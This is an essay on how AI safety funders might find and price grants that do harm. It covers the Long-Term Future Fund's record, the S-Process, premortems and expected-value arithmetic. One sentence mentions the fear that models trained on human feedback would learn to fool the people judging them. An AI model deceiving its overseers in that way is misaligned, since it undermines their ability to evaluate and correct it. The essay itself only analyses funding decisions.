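People have long made a similar argument about drug regulators. In a 1974 speech to the National Press Club, Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. He said hearings that criticised approvals had been too frequent to count. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify, but when someone dies before a useful drug reaches the market, their relatives usually never learn that it would have helped. An official who wants to avoid hearings will therefore delay too many good drugs.

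A funder who is blamed for bad grants but never for refusing good ones will refuse too many. The Long-Term Future Fund also had grants it could not make for legal or publicity reasons, so this pressure is not limited to one couple's giving.

The table compares an unusual but promising project with one that accelerates AI. All the figures are invented. "Noticed" means the share of an effect for which the person deciding gets credit or blame.

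| | Unusual project | Accelerating project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 80% chance of 10 = 8 | 50% chance of 10 = 5 |
| Expected harm | 20% chance of 10 = 2 | 50% chance of 15 = 7.5 |
| True value | 6 | −2.5 |
| Benefit noticed | 20% | 100% |
| Harm noticed | 100% | 20% |
| Value as it appears to the funder | 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 |

The funder gets both decisions wrong. It approves a project only if

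expected benefit / expected harm > share of harm noticed / share of benefit noticed.

For the unusual project, the right-hand side is 5, so a benefit four times the harm is not enough. For the accelerating project, it is 0.2, so a benefit two-thirds the size of the harm is more than enough. The funder therefore tends to refuse projects that would harm the funder and approve those that would harm everyone else.

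The comparison with drugs has limits. A regulator can keep a drug off the market, but an applicant rejected by one donor can try another. This difference is smaller in AI safety, where one funder supplies most of the money. Drug companies also run controlled trials, which let researchers estimate how much a delay harmed patients. There is no comparable evidence for estimating the harm from leaving a research group unfunded.

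Some people do complain about refusals. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the Food and Drug Administration because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. Good Ventures' grantees also knew what they had lost, and told Moskovitz so at length. But shrimp can't complain, and neither can people who never started an organisation because its natural funder had left the field. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had discouraged people in ways he had not intended. The bias should therefore be strongest against new ideas and weaker against established grantees, who can complain when they are cut off.

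Horizon's case combines both kinds of harm. Journalists named Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz, so the people who had made the decision suffered some of the harm themselves. But a think tank that lost a meeting because of the same article had no way to make them compensate it. The funders could have worried too much about the headlines and still too little about the damage to everyone else.

A funder who responds to bad press by becoming more cautious in general will mostly refuse projects that look odd. It would reject shrimp welfare well before it rejected a respectable benchmark that helps companies train better agents, because benchmarks rarely attract bad press.

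## The Long-Term Future Fund's record of its harmful grants

A funder could correct some of these errors by finding out which of its own grants did harm. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, mostly for AI safety, from 2017 until it closed in 2026, and it published a good deal about them. But one of its managers admitted in 2023 that he could not name its ten worst grants, and the fund apparently never published a list of them.

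### Small grants to individuals

When the fund started, few others gave money for AI safety. Individuals could apply at any time without an introduction. Many grants paid a person's living costs during a few months of research or study. In 2019, for example, the fund gave someone $10,000 to learn modern AI techniques before starting a doctorate. Most of the managers spent the bulk of their time on other jobs in the field. By early 2023 they were receiving about 90 applications and spending about $1 million a month.

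The fund kept a public database of its grants and published reports that explained some of them at length. Its report for January 2022 to April 2023 left out details about 52 grantees, who had asked for privacy and had received a total of $1.41 million. According to the managers, most people who asked for privacy did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism, and only a few had dangerous information to protect.

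Outsiders could learn much more from this record about benefits than about harms. The ARM Fund, an offshoot, names one of the Long-Term Future Fund's better grants, an early payment for Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI risk, but no bad ones. The Long-Term Future Fund once described nine disguised examples of grants near its funding threshold to show donors what extra money would buy. The descriptions cover the applicants' papers, the growth of their groups and the satisfaction ratings of their workshops, but none mentions a way the project could do damage.

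### The donation withheld in 2023

The potential donor who held back $300,000 to $400,000 for fear of funding acceleration did not ask the fund to change their mind. The donor thought it would be a "quixotic task" to find out how far the fear was justified, but suggested that other donors might like reassurance that the fund was not net-negative.

Linch Zhang, one of the managers, replied that he could not convince anyone that a donation was definitely net positive, "because such a claim wouldn't be true". He doubted that any project meant to improve the long-term future had more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing more good than harm. He also wrote that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well. He could not list the ten that had turned out worst or estimate how bad they had been. He said the fund was working on this.

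Zhang guessed that the fund was better at avoiding acceleration than most or all comparable funders. But it was also trying to do as much good as possible, so a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding acceleration could probably do better alone. He sometimes warned colleagues about particular grants and found that they took the warnings seriously. Most of his warnings were about applicants' professional integrity or how they treated other people, and possibly none was about acceleration. This may be because someone who has been mistreated can tell a fund manager about it.

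Another manager, who had recently evaluated more of the AI safety applications than anyone else, argued that safety research adds little to capabilities and pointed out that refusing a grant can also speed up AI. He said he knew people who were applying for capabilities jobs at Anthropic because they wanted a fairly secure job close to safety and could find nothing better. He suspected that many of the people he wanted to fund but could not afford to would be less likely to join such a company if they had a grant.

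Zhang agreed, but only while money was so short. With a bigger budget, the fund would again pay promising people to build their skills, and he expected more of those grants to end up advancing capabilities. The withheld donation might therefore have slowed or sped up AI development, depending partly on how much other people gave.

Anyone compiling a list of the worst grants would have to decide whether grantees who went to work at the big AI companies were doing harm there. Zhang thought that safety jobs at these companies were good or even great for the world and that most other technical jobs there were harmful, but he accepted that reasonable people disagreed about the safety jobs. Because of that disagreement, two careful auditors who knew where every grantee now worked could still produce different lists.

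There is no sign that the Long-Term Future Fund ever published a record of its harmful grants. In 2023 its managers said they were evaluating some past grants, particularly those that paid people to build up their skills, and hoped to involve outside groups to reduce bias. Such a review would mainly show whether the recipients had moved into useful work. The announcement of the fund's closure discusses its track record but does not mention harmful grants. The managers may have kept a private list of harmful grants, which could have improved their decisions but would not have helped donors.

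### Grants as slightly favourable coin flips

When a commenter asked where the 60% or 70% came from, Zhang answered that a grant's benefits depend on a long series of steps, any of which may fail. Another commenter listed ways a research grant could backfire. For instance, the research might look promising and waste other people's time, or a researcher with poor judgement might discredit a good idea.

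Zhang compared a funder's grants to a series of coin flips, each slightly more likely to come up heads than tails. A head adds one unit of good and a tail takes one away. No single flip is reliable, but a large number of them should come out ahead. He did not work through an example, so the figures here are illustrative. If a fund makes 100 independent grants and each has a 60% chance of heads, the expected total is

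100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +20,

and the chance of a negative total is only about 2%.

A single donor has less protection. The nine disguised examples averaged about $63,000, so the withheld donation would have paid for five or six grants of that size. With five flips, the chance of more tails than heads is about 32%.

Even a large fund may be less safe than this suggests, because its grants depend on shared assumptions. Zhang's example was field-building. A fund may support many kinds of training and outreach, but if it is wrong about a few important things, nearly all of them may advance capabilities more than safety. Suppose that there is a correlation of 0.1 between the results of any two grants. The expected total is still +20, but its standard deviation rises from about 10 to

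√(100 × 0.96 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)) ≈ 32,

and the chance of a negative total rises to about 27%. This is the same risk as with nine independent grants. Making more grants would hardly help, since with 1,000 of them the chance would still be about 26%.

Zhang also worried that one unexpectedly bad grant could wipe out the good done by all the others. Such outcomes, unlikely but very bad, make up a project's negative tail. Suppose that the grants are independent again, but each also carries a 1% chance of an extra loss of 50 units. The expected total becomes

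20 − 100 × 0.01 × 50 = −30,

so the fund would do better to make no grants at all. But the chance that none of its 100 grants causes such a loss is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

More than a third of funds in this position would therefore make 100 grants without a disaster. Those funds would be 20 units ahead on average, so their managers would have good reason to think their method worked.

The example leaves out the possibility that a grant does far more good than anyone expected. If each grant also had a 1% chance of an extra gain of 50, the expected total would return to +20. Whether the fund does good or harm would then depend on which of the two rare events is more common, and 100 grants would provide very little evidence about that.

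Zhang's impression was that a funder gets a fair number of flips, that one or a few of them may well outweigh the rest, and that the correlation is high but not close to 1. He asked people not to rely on his exact probabilities.

### What a clean record proves

A fund can learn something from a record without disasters, but how much depends on whether it would have noticed one. Suppose that a fund thinks it equally likely that its grants carry the 1% risk and that they carry no such risk. The expected total for its next 100 grants is halfway between −30 and +20, or −5. It makes 100 grants and sees no disaster. If every disaster would have been visible, the probability that the risk is real falls from 50% to

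0.37 / (0.37 + 1) ≈ 27%,

and the expected total for the next 100 grants rises to about +7. If the fund would have noticed only one disaster in five, it learns much less.

| Disasters the fund would notice | Chance of a clean record if the risk is real | Probability of the risk after a clean record | Expected total of the next 100 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 27% | +6.6 |
| One in five | 82% | 45% | −2.5 |
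| None | 100% | 50% | −5 |

If two funds have the same clean record, but one would have noticed every disaster and the other only a fifth of them, the first should keep making grants and the second should stop. A fund would probably notice most scandals involving its grantees, but few cases in which its grants sped up AI. It could therefore reasonably take comfort from years without a scandal, but not from years without reports that it had sped up AI.

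Small harms are also hard to learn from. If an auditor could correctly judge whether each of 100 independent grants had done good or harm, a success rate of 60% would be just distinguishable from 50%. If the auditor misjudged 30% of them, the apparent success rate would be

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%,

and the fund would need about 600 grants to distinguish that from 50% with the same confidence. The list that Zhang could not provide would have been a better use of an auditor's time than a verdict on every grant, because a single loss of 50 matters as much as fifty ordinary failures.

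### Looking for harm before paying

The fund relied mainly on its managers' judgement of each application. In 2023 one manager guessed that they did explicit cost-benefit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. The same person often handled several similar applications and did not need to repeat the calculation for each one. Another manager estimated the value of whole classes of grant, such as stipends for independent researchers, and used rules of thumb for individual grants. This saves time, but a calculation for a whole class can't show that one researcher's project is much more dangerous than the others.

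Managers also differed in how much weight they gave acceleration. One was very worried about it and tried to account for it in his evaluations, but by 2023 he was doing only a small minority of the fund's evaluations.

The ARM Fund describes a more formal process. One manager assesses an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. A manager who expects harm can therefore stop a grant that two colleagues strongly support. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and two managers score a project at 4. If a third thinks it useless and gives it 0, the average is 2.7 and it passes, but if the third thinks it harmful and gives it −5, the average is 1 and it fails.

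But the scale limits how much harm can count. A manager who thinks a project could do a hundred times as much harm as a good grant does good still can't score it below −5. If four colleagues each gave it a 5, the average would be 3 and the project would pass.

Some grants fell through because of legal or publicity concerns unrelated to their effect on the world. Zhang said that a manager tried to find another funder for the most promising of these. In 2026 the fund's head wrote that many of the grants the managers had been most excited about had also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Some would have gone to companies or to work close to politics. Over time he came to consider only what the charity could handle. The charity had staff to protect it from risky grants, but the fund had no equally firm way to check whether a grant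 had sped up AI development after paying for it.

### The closure

In 2026 the managers decided to step down and close the fund. The head explained that other funders now supported much of the same work, that he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable, and that he did not want to keep working within the charity's legal limits. They planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The rest would help start the Transformative AI Fund, under a different leader.

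Caleb Parikh, the head of the Long-Term Future Fund, chose not to pass on the fund's old name because he thought its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Several of those people are still choosing grants, which is a good reason to want a list of the fund's worst grants even now. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invites donors to rely on evaluators with strong track records. The first group of evaluators includes Parikh and Oliver Habryka himself, who was also a manager of the fund. Donors can look up many of the fund's grants, but they can't see which ones the managers now think did harm.

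### How Lightcone Commons combines rankings

Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"), which Habryka's team and others developed for Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka expected donors to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026.

Each evaluator writes down how they would spend the money if nobody else were giving any. For example, an evaluator might fund one project until another dollar would do as much good at a second project, then fund both until a third is equally good, and so on. Donors rank the evaluators in the same way, or rank projects directly. The software then allocates each evaluator's share of the money in the order that evaluator chose. If several evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

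Suppose three evaluators have $1 million each, and two of them want a project to receive $150,000. If the third agrees, each pays $50,000. If the third thinks the project is harmful and refuses, the other two pay $75,000 each, and the project still gets $150,000 as long as it ranks high enough on their lists. The objector keeps $50,000 to spend elsewhere, while the supporters have $50,000 less between them for the projects at the bottom of their lists. An objection therefore directly reduces a project's total only if the objector would otherwise have been willing to give it more than the supporters would.

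The outcome is the same whether the third evaluator finds the project slightly disappointing or disastrous. Habryka provides no way for donors or evaluators to block one another's grants, because he wants people with very different worldviews to be able to fund things together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's version also generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

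The Survival and Flourishing Fund does let evaluators publicly disown a grant. In 2024, at least two of them disowned a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which was still recommended for $119,000. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) marks a $667,000 recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio with the same two asterisks used for the 2024 grant. Neither is an AI safety group, but the same rules apply to all applicants.

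Low ratings count more directly in one part of that system, an artificial evaluator that the software creates by averaging everyone's valuations. Each low rating reduces the amount this evaluator would give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that the artificial evaluator directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, or about 10%. This evaluator gave Ovelle Bio $108,000, so averaging did not stop that grant either. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts. In 2026, nine outsiders whom the organisers consulted about disputed grants gave him and other donors further advice.

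### What an objector can do

An evaluator who thinks a project harmful can still try to persuade the others. One evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round wrote that, except through persuasion, the process hardly distinguished a project that "isn't that great" from one that was "actively terrible". Some of the six evaluators had planned to support organisations that others thought harmful, but persuasion had an effect, and many of those organisations received nothing.

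At the start of the round, any one evaluator could keep a grant off the public list but could not stop the grant itself. The evaluators unanimously gave up this power. They preferred a complete list, and an evaluator who didn't use the power would have seemed to endorse the grant.

Lightcone Commons makes persuasion easier in some ways. Evaluators can comment on one another's work and record debates, and donors can move their money away from an evaluator whose choices worry them. But evaluators do not have to attend meetings or consider every application. This is reasonable, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications and each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours, which would leave about nine minutes per application. However, the one person who would have recognised a danger may never open the application.

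Evaluators also earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them. An evaluator earns $10,000 for recommending a $500,000 grant but nothing directly for persuading others not to make it. A good objection could still earn the objector money later if it leads donors to trust them with more funds. Some donors also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. Unless the donor asks for a review, these grants can go out before anyone can object, which increases the risk of the unilateralist's curse.

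A veto would guard against the curse but block too many good projects. The 2021 evaluator tried to devise a formula that would count objections without giving anyone a veto, but every version he considered created bad incentives. For example, an evaluator who merely disliked a project could exaggerate its harm. Evaluators also have no common unit, so one person's score of −10 may mean something quite different from another's. He suggested that evaluators enter negative scores that everyone could see, and that each of the others decide how much weight to give them.

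## Premortems and what experiments show about them

An evaluator can object to a harm only if somebody has thought of it. A premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already gone wrong and writes down why, is an easy way to think of more harms before spending any money. In experiments it has usually made people less sure of their plans, and it may help them notice more problems. There is much less evidence that it improves forecasts or decisions. In the usual version, participants explain why a plan failed, so they may overlook the harms of an AI safety project that achieves everything its team set out to do.

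### Klein's procedure

The standard premortem instructions below come from *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a short article for managers by Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions at work.

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
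4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until the leader has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

According to Klein, people who see a weakness in a plan are often reluctant to mention it. In a premortem, finding weaknesses is the task, so nobody looks disloyal for doing it. He describes a project to give military planners new software. One team member had said nothing during a long opening meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to bring it up. The team adopted it, and Klein says the project was highly successful.

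The story shows how a premortem can help, but Klein chose it, and someone might have noticed the slow laptops anyway.

### The 30% figure

Articles on premortems often cite a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the research, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The chapter corrects Klein's claim that they found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

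Later writers describe the original finding even less accurately. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a public health paper, describes it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a pre mortem* describes it as a 30% chance of identifying them correctly. The experiment could not have measured either, because someone who has just heard the outcome isn't predicting it.

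Longer lists can still be useful. Suppose that a project has one hidden flaw, and that each reason a team writes down has an independent 5% chance of naming it. With 10 reasons the team's chance of finding the flaw is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and with 13 reasons it is about 49%. If people think of their best reasons first, however, the three extra ones may be worse. With a 1% chance each, they would raise the total only to about 42%.

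### Confidence and lists of risks

Klein, Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins ran one of the first direct tests in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to five conditions. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced students' confidence about twice as much as listing either its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. They may have improved the plan, or they may only have felt better because they had an answer to each problem.

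*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar result from 53 students who assessed a plan for handling a security breach at a university. Students who imagined the plan's complete failure lost more confidence in it than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups. The sample is too small to show that the two work equally well, but the result gives no reason to think a funder must assemble a team.

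Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident beforehand, and nobody knew how well either plan would have worked. A drop in confidence helps a funder choose between projects only if it is larger for the harmful ones. The students in each experiment judged a single plan, so the results can't show whether they would have lost more confidence in a worse one.

An experiment published in 2016 by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff is more useful to a funder because it measured the quality of the risks people found. The 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan, drawn from a real case, to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics who did not know which method a team had used scored its risks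 for creativity and plausibility.

The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both measures and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to find the serious problems that people had missed in the real case. This is the best evidence that premortems uncover real dangers. But the study used only one scenario, and 101 people in teams of that size make between 17 and 25 teams, or about ten in each group. The dangers were also reasons a torpedo might not work, which engineers know a lot about, while few people have comparable experience of a safety project that worked but also did damage.

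Comparisons of premortems with an exercise in which people describe the worst case for a plan have given mixed results. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons among 72 people, but the premortem produced more among 82 people.

### Forecasts and decisions

In a standard handbook on judgment, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) wrote that a premortem, in which people imagine that a project has already failed, should "in principle" reduce excessive optimism and encourage people to plan for more possibilities. They also wrote that more research was needed.

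*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest later study, reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagining exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, particularly compared with imagining success, but the people who did it were no more likely to take action to improve their results, such as doing research or updating a prediction. They also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather.

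These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and no project manager reviewed their lists. In a field test closer to Klein's procedure, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six short exercises, using a premortem for half and standard military planning for the rest. With the premortem they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer. So a premortem can improve what a team does next, at least when it carries out its plan right away. An AI safety grant, by contrast, lasts for years, and much of its effect depends on people outside the team.

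None of these experiments establishes that people make more accurate forecasts after a premortem. Keysor and colleagues listed forecasts as a subject for future studies.

### When the project meets its goals

In MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018), a worksheet from an American research organisation, teams imagine a future in which the activity "fails to achieve its objective". Klein's examples are imagined failures of the same kind. In one, the software is too slow, and in another, at a different company, a research team misses the deadline for presenting its business case.

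If OpenAI's safety researchers had run a premortem in 2017 on their work on human feedback, they would probably have written that human judgments cost too much, as most researchers then thought, or that models would learn to fool the people judging them. They would have had no reason to list ChatGPT, because the method worked and critics object to what companies did with it.

For a project like this, the leader should instead ask participants to imagine that three years have passed, the project has met every goal in its proposal, and the world is worse because of it. Participants then explain how that happened.

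Without the words "because of it", people can list wars, recessions and reckless companies that would have done the same damage anyway. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that many will blame outside forces even with those words, and in AI safety they will often be partly right, since most of the feared harms depend on someone else's decision. Each story should therefore include something the project supplied that the company would otherwise have lacked or got later.

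Applicants have a reason to write weak stories, because describing a convincing harm may lose them the grant. In Klein's setting, by contrast, everyone wants the plan to work, so a good objection helps them all. A funder could wait until it has provisionally approved the grant and promise to use the stories only to set conditions, but then it couldn't refuse a project that turned out to look terrible. It would probably do better to ask a few outsiders as well, including someone who has worked on products at an AI company and knows what one would find useful.

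### A premortem for an invented benchmark

Suppose a team of six asks for $1.2 million over two years to build a public benchmark for AI agents. The team will publish 200 office tasks, such as reconciling accounts, with programs that grade the results. It wants to warn officials when agents become able to do this work. The proposal resembles the benchmark grants of 2024, but the details are invented. For the premortem, the reviewers imagine that everyone in the field now uses the benchmark and that it has done more harm than good.

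| How the benchmark did harm | Early sign | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Developers trained agents on the tasks, so capable agents arrived sooner | The tasks, or close copies, appear in a public training set | Stop publishing tasks if a leading developer trains on them |
| The team built an agent to try out the tasks, and companies copied its design | The team spends more time on its agent each month | Stop improving the agent if it takes over 10% of staff time in a quarter |
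| Companies advertised their scores, and rivals rushed out agents of their own | Companies ask for scores in time for product launches | Stop ranking agents if two rivals advertise their scores in the same quarter |
| The grading programs rejected correct work, and officials relied on the low scores to postpone safety rules | Accountants find correct work among the failed attempts | Stop reporting scores if more than 5 of 50 failed attempts were correct |
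| Team members used what they had learned to sell training tasks to AI developers | A developer asks to buy tasks or hire staff | Stop payments if the team agrees to sell, or if two members leave to do so |

A standard premortem would probably have produced the story about faulty grading, because a benchmark that rejects correct work also fails as a measurement. It would probably have missed the other four stories, because in those the benchmark can be as good as the team promised.

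Some of these conditions would come too late unless the funder changed the grant first. Nobody can unpublish a task, so if the team released all 200 on the first day, a rule against publishing more would protect nothing. The team could instead release 50 and hold back the rest for a year. Likewise, the funder can stop payments only if it pays in instalments.

The reviewers might also find a change that makes one of the stories less likely. For instance, the team could keep the grading programs on its own server and limit how many attempts each user may submit. Developers could then test an agent, but training one would be much harder because it can take many thousands of graded attempts. The drawback, as with private tasks, is that sceptics couldn't inspect the grading.

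The absence of some signs is also stronger evidence than the absence of others. The team has its own records of staff time, so a quarter with little work on the agent is good evidence that the second story is not happening. AI companies rarely disclose all their training data, so a year without news of anyone training on the tasks is much weaker evidence that no one is. Even if such news appeared, the funder would learn only that harm had become more likely, not how much sooner capable agents would arrive.

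An imaginative reviewer could write five such stories about almost any project, even a reading group, so the number of stories is no reason to refuse a grant. The funder still has to estimate how probable each story is and how bad it would be.

A funder that imagines only harm will also become too cautious. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) avoids a similar problem in forecasting with a premortem prompt that has a language model imagine first that the consensus forecast was far too high, and then that it was far too low. A funder could likewise ask reviewers to imagine that refusing to fund the benchmark was a mistake, perhaps because officials had no warning, or because an AI company paid for the benchmark and kept control of it.

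### Dark logic models

Public health researchers have a slower method for the same problem. Evaluators often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps from a programme's activities to its intended results. In 2015 Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed also drawing a "dark logic model" of the steps by which the programme could do harm. Evaluators would base it on theories of how people respond to a programme in their particular circumstances, evidence from similar programmes, and conversations with local people who can see what might go wrong. Bonell and colleagues tried the idea retrospectively on a youth work programme that appeared to have increased teenage pregnancy, which it was supposed to reduce.

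A premortem depends mostly on what its participants think of, whereas a dark logic model also uses what happened elsewhere. For the invented benchmark, the obvious comparison is SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose problems turned up in the training data of leading models. A reviewer who looked at that history would list training on the tasks first, without having to imagine it.

Drawing out the steps can also show which precautions would help. In the first story, developers copy the published tasks and grading programs, train agents on them and sell better agents sooner. The fifth story ends the same way, but the developers get their tasks from former members of the team. Keeping the grading programs private would interrupt the first route but not the other, because former members take their skills with them.

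Bonell and colleagues meant the diagram to guide an evaluation, which in public health can be a trial with a control group. An evaluator who suspects that a youth programme increases pregnancies can count pregnancies in both groups. An AI safety project has no such control group, so evaluators can check only the early steps, such as whether developers copied the tasks.

No AI safety funder appears to have published a premortem or a dark logic model for one of its grants. Cotra's reasoning about her benchmark programme partly resembled the changed prompt, since she considered how the programme's success could speed up AI. The ARM Fund's managers also assess each application's drawbacks, which requires neither method.

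No one seems to have tested the changed prompt either, though the torpedo experiment could be adapted for it. Researchers could give teams disguised descriptions of old projects, tell half the teams that each project had failed, and tell the other half that it had met its goals and done harm. Experts who didn't know which instruction a team had received would compare its list with what happened. Some of the projects should be harmless, because an instruction that made people suspicious of everything would catch every harmful project but wouldn't help anyone tell harmful projects from harmless ones. It would be hard to find enough projects that met their goals and did well-documented harm.

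## Estimating and pricing negative outcomes

A premortem gives a funder a list of ways a project could do harm. To decide whether to fund the project, someone still has to estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, and weigh the bad outcomes against the good ones. The decision often depends on the probability of a rare outcome, which is hard to estimate. Some people would rather leave the estimating to investors who buy shares in charitable projects. But in the simplest version of that scheme, investors profit when a project succeeds and pay no more when it causes a disaster than when it simply fails.

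### A grant worth −3

Suppose a reviewer thinks a project has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 25% chance of doing nothing and a 5% chance of doing 200 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × (−200) = 7 − 10 = −3.

The reviewer should turn the project down, although it is fourteen times as likely to do good as harm. A reviewer who left out the negative outcomes would value it at 7.

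If the chance of success stays at 70%, the project breaks even when the chance of disaster is 7 / 200 = 3.5%. The size of the disaster matters just as much, as the table shows.

| Chance of disaster | Loss of 100 | Loss of 200 | Loss of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6 | +5 | +3 |
| 3% | +4 | +1 | −5 |
| 5% | +2 | −3 | −13 |

A reviewer who is sure the chance of a loss is 5%, but can't say whether the loss would be 100 or 200, doesn't know whether the project is worth funding.

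### Telling 3% from 5%

It takes many cases to check whether events that a forecaster calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. If each of 100 independent grants had a 5% chance of disaster, a funder would see three or fewer disasters about 26% of the time. If the chance were 3%, the funder would see five or more about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 3% rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the funder would need about 540 grants. It would also have to notice every disaster, and the Long-Term Future Fund could not list its ten worst grants.

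A good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that a forecaster estimates small probabilities accurately. If the true chance of an event is 5% and the forecaster says 3%, the error adds on average only 0.0004 to their Brier score, which penalizes errors in stated probabilities. Saying 50% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore score very well overall while making errors that reverse the decision on a grant like this one.

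So probably no one can reliably tell 3% from 5% for an AI safety project, but the funder loses little by confusing them. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should use 4%, which makes the grant worth −1, and refuse. Refusing forgoes 1 unit if the true figure is 3%, while funding the project would lose 3 units if it is 5%.

The serious mistake is to fund a project whose chance of disaster is really 20%. With a 70% chance of success, that project has an expected value of 7 − 40 = −33. This error is also much easier to detect. Among 20 grants with a 3% chance of disaster each, three or more disasters would occur only 2% of the time, but at 20% each they would occur 79% of the time. A funder therefore mainly needs reviewers who can spot the few proposals with an unusually high chance of disaster. It is unknown whether AI safety reviewers can do even that, because testing them would require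 a record of past harms.

### Using a rough estimate

Two reviewers may both call a project "somewhat risky" without realising that they disagree. If one writes down a 1% chance of harm and the other 8%, they value the grant at +5 and −9, and can discuss why their estimates differ. Perhaps the second reviewer knows of a company that would use the results. The reviewers may also agree about the probability but imagine very different disasters.

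A funder can also use the numbers to decide in advance how much doubt to accept. It could require the expected benefit to be at least twice the expected harm, which in this example means a chance of disaster below 1.75%. The applicant would then have to give reasons for thinking the risk was that low. A strict rule will block some good projects, and the funder should take that loss into account when choosing it.

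Estimates are most useful for changing a project, because a change can be worth making across a wide range of estimates. Suppose the team could keep part of its work private, which would reduce the benefit of success from 10 to 8 and the chance of disaster by 60%. If that chance was 5%, it falls to 2%, and the grant is now worth

0.70 × 8 − 0.02 × 200 = +1.6

instead of −3. If it was 3%, the grant improves from +1 to +3.2. The change pays for itself whenever the original chance of disaster is above about 1.2%. Reviewers who could argue for weeks about 3% and 5% can agree on it at once.

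### Cost-effectiveness models

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities published a model that allows negative results. It compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Users enter a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity. The software draws a value from each range, calculates a result and repeats this 150,000 times. Each simulated project randomly succeeds, fails or backfires, and the default settings give AI projects a real chance of backfiring.

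A forum commenter listed the placeholder values for a large AI safety project. It has a 97.3% chance of doing nothing. Otherwise it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the help. If a success counts as 1, a project that has any effect is worth

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61

on average, so the risk of backfiring removes about 13% of the expected benefit. With the same probabilities, the project would become net-negative only if a backfire did more than 2.3 times as much harm as a success did good. But the commenter added that almost all the estimates turned negative under rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. The sign can thus depend on the funder's attitude to risk as well as on the facts.

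Rethink Priorities found that when the model allowed for a long future, the average of 150,000 draws could be positive in one run and negative in the next. It became stable only after billions of draws. Rare, enormous outcomes can cause this. Suppose an outcome large enough to determine the average occurs once in a million draws. A run of 150,000 draws will miss it 86% of the time, and a run that includes it once will overstate its frequency by a factor of nearly seven.

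More computing fixes that problem but doesn't improve the inputs. The model draws each quantity independently, and Rethink Priorities points out that a link between two of them could reverse the result. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread through space quickly, preventing extinction might look massively harmful on average. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces the series, says that it is difficult to have much confidence in any particular estimate because we can have little confidence in any particular scenario.

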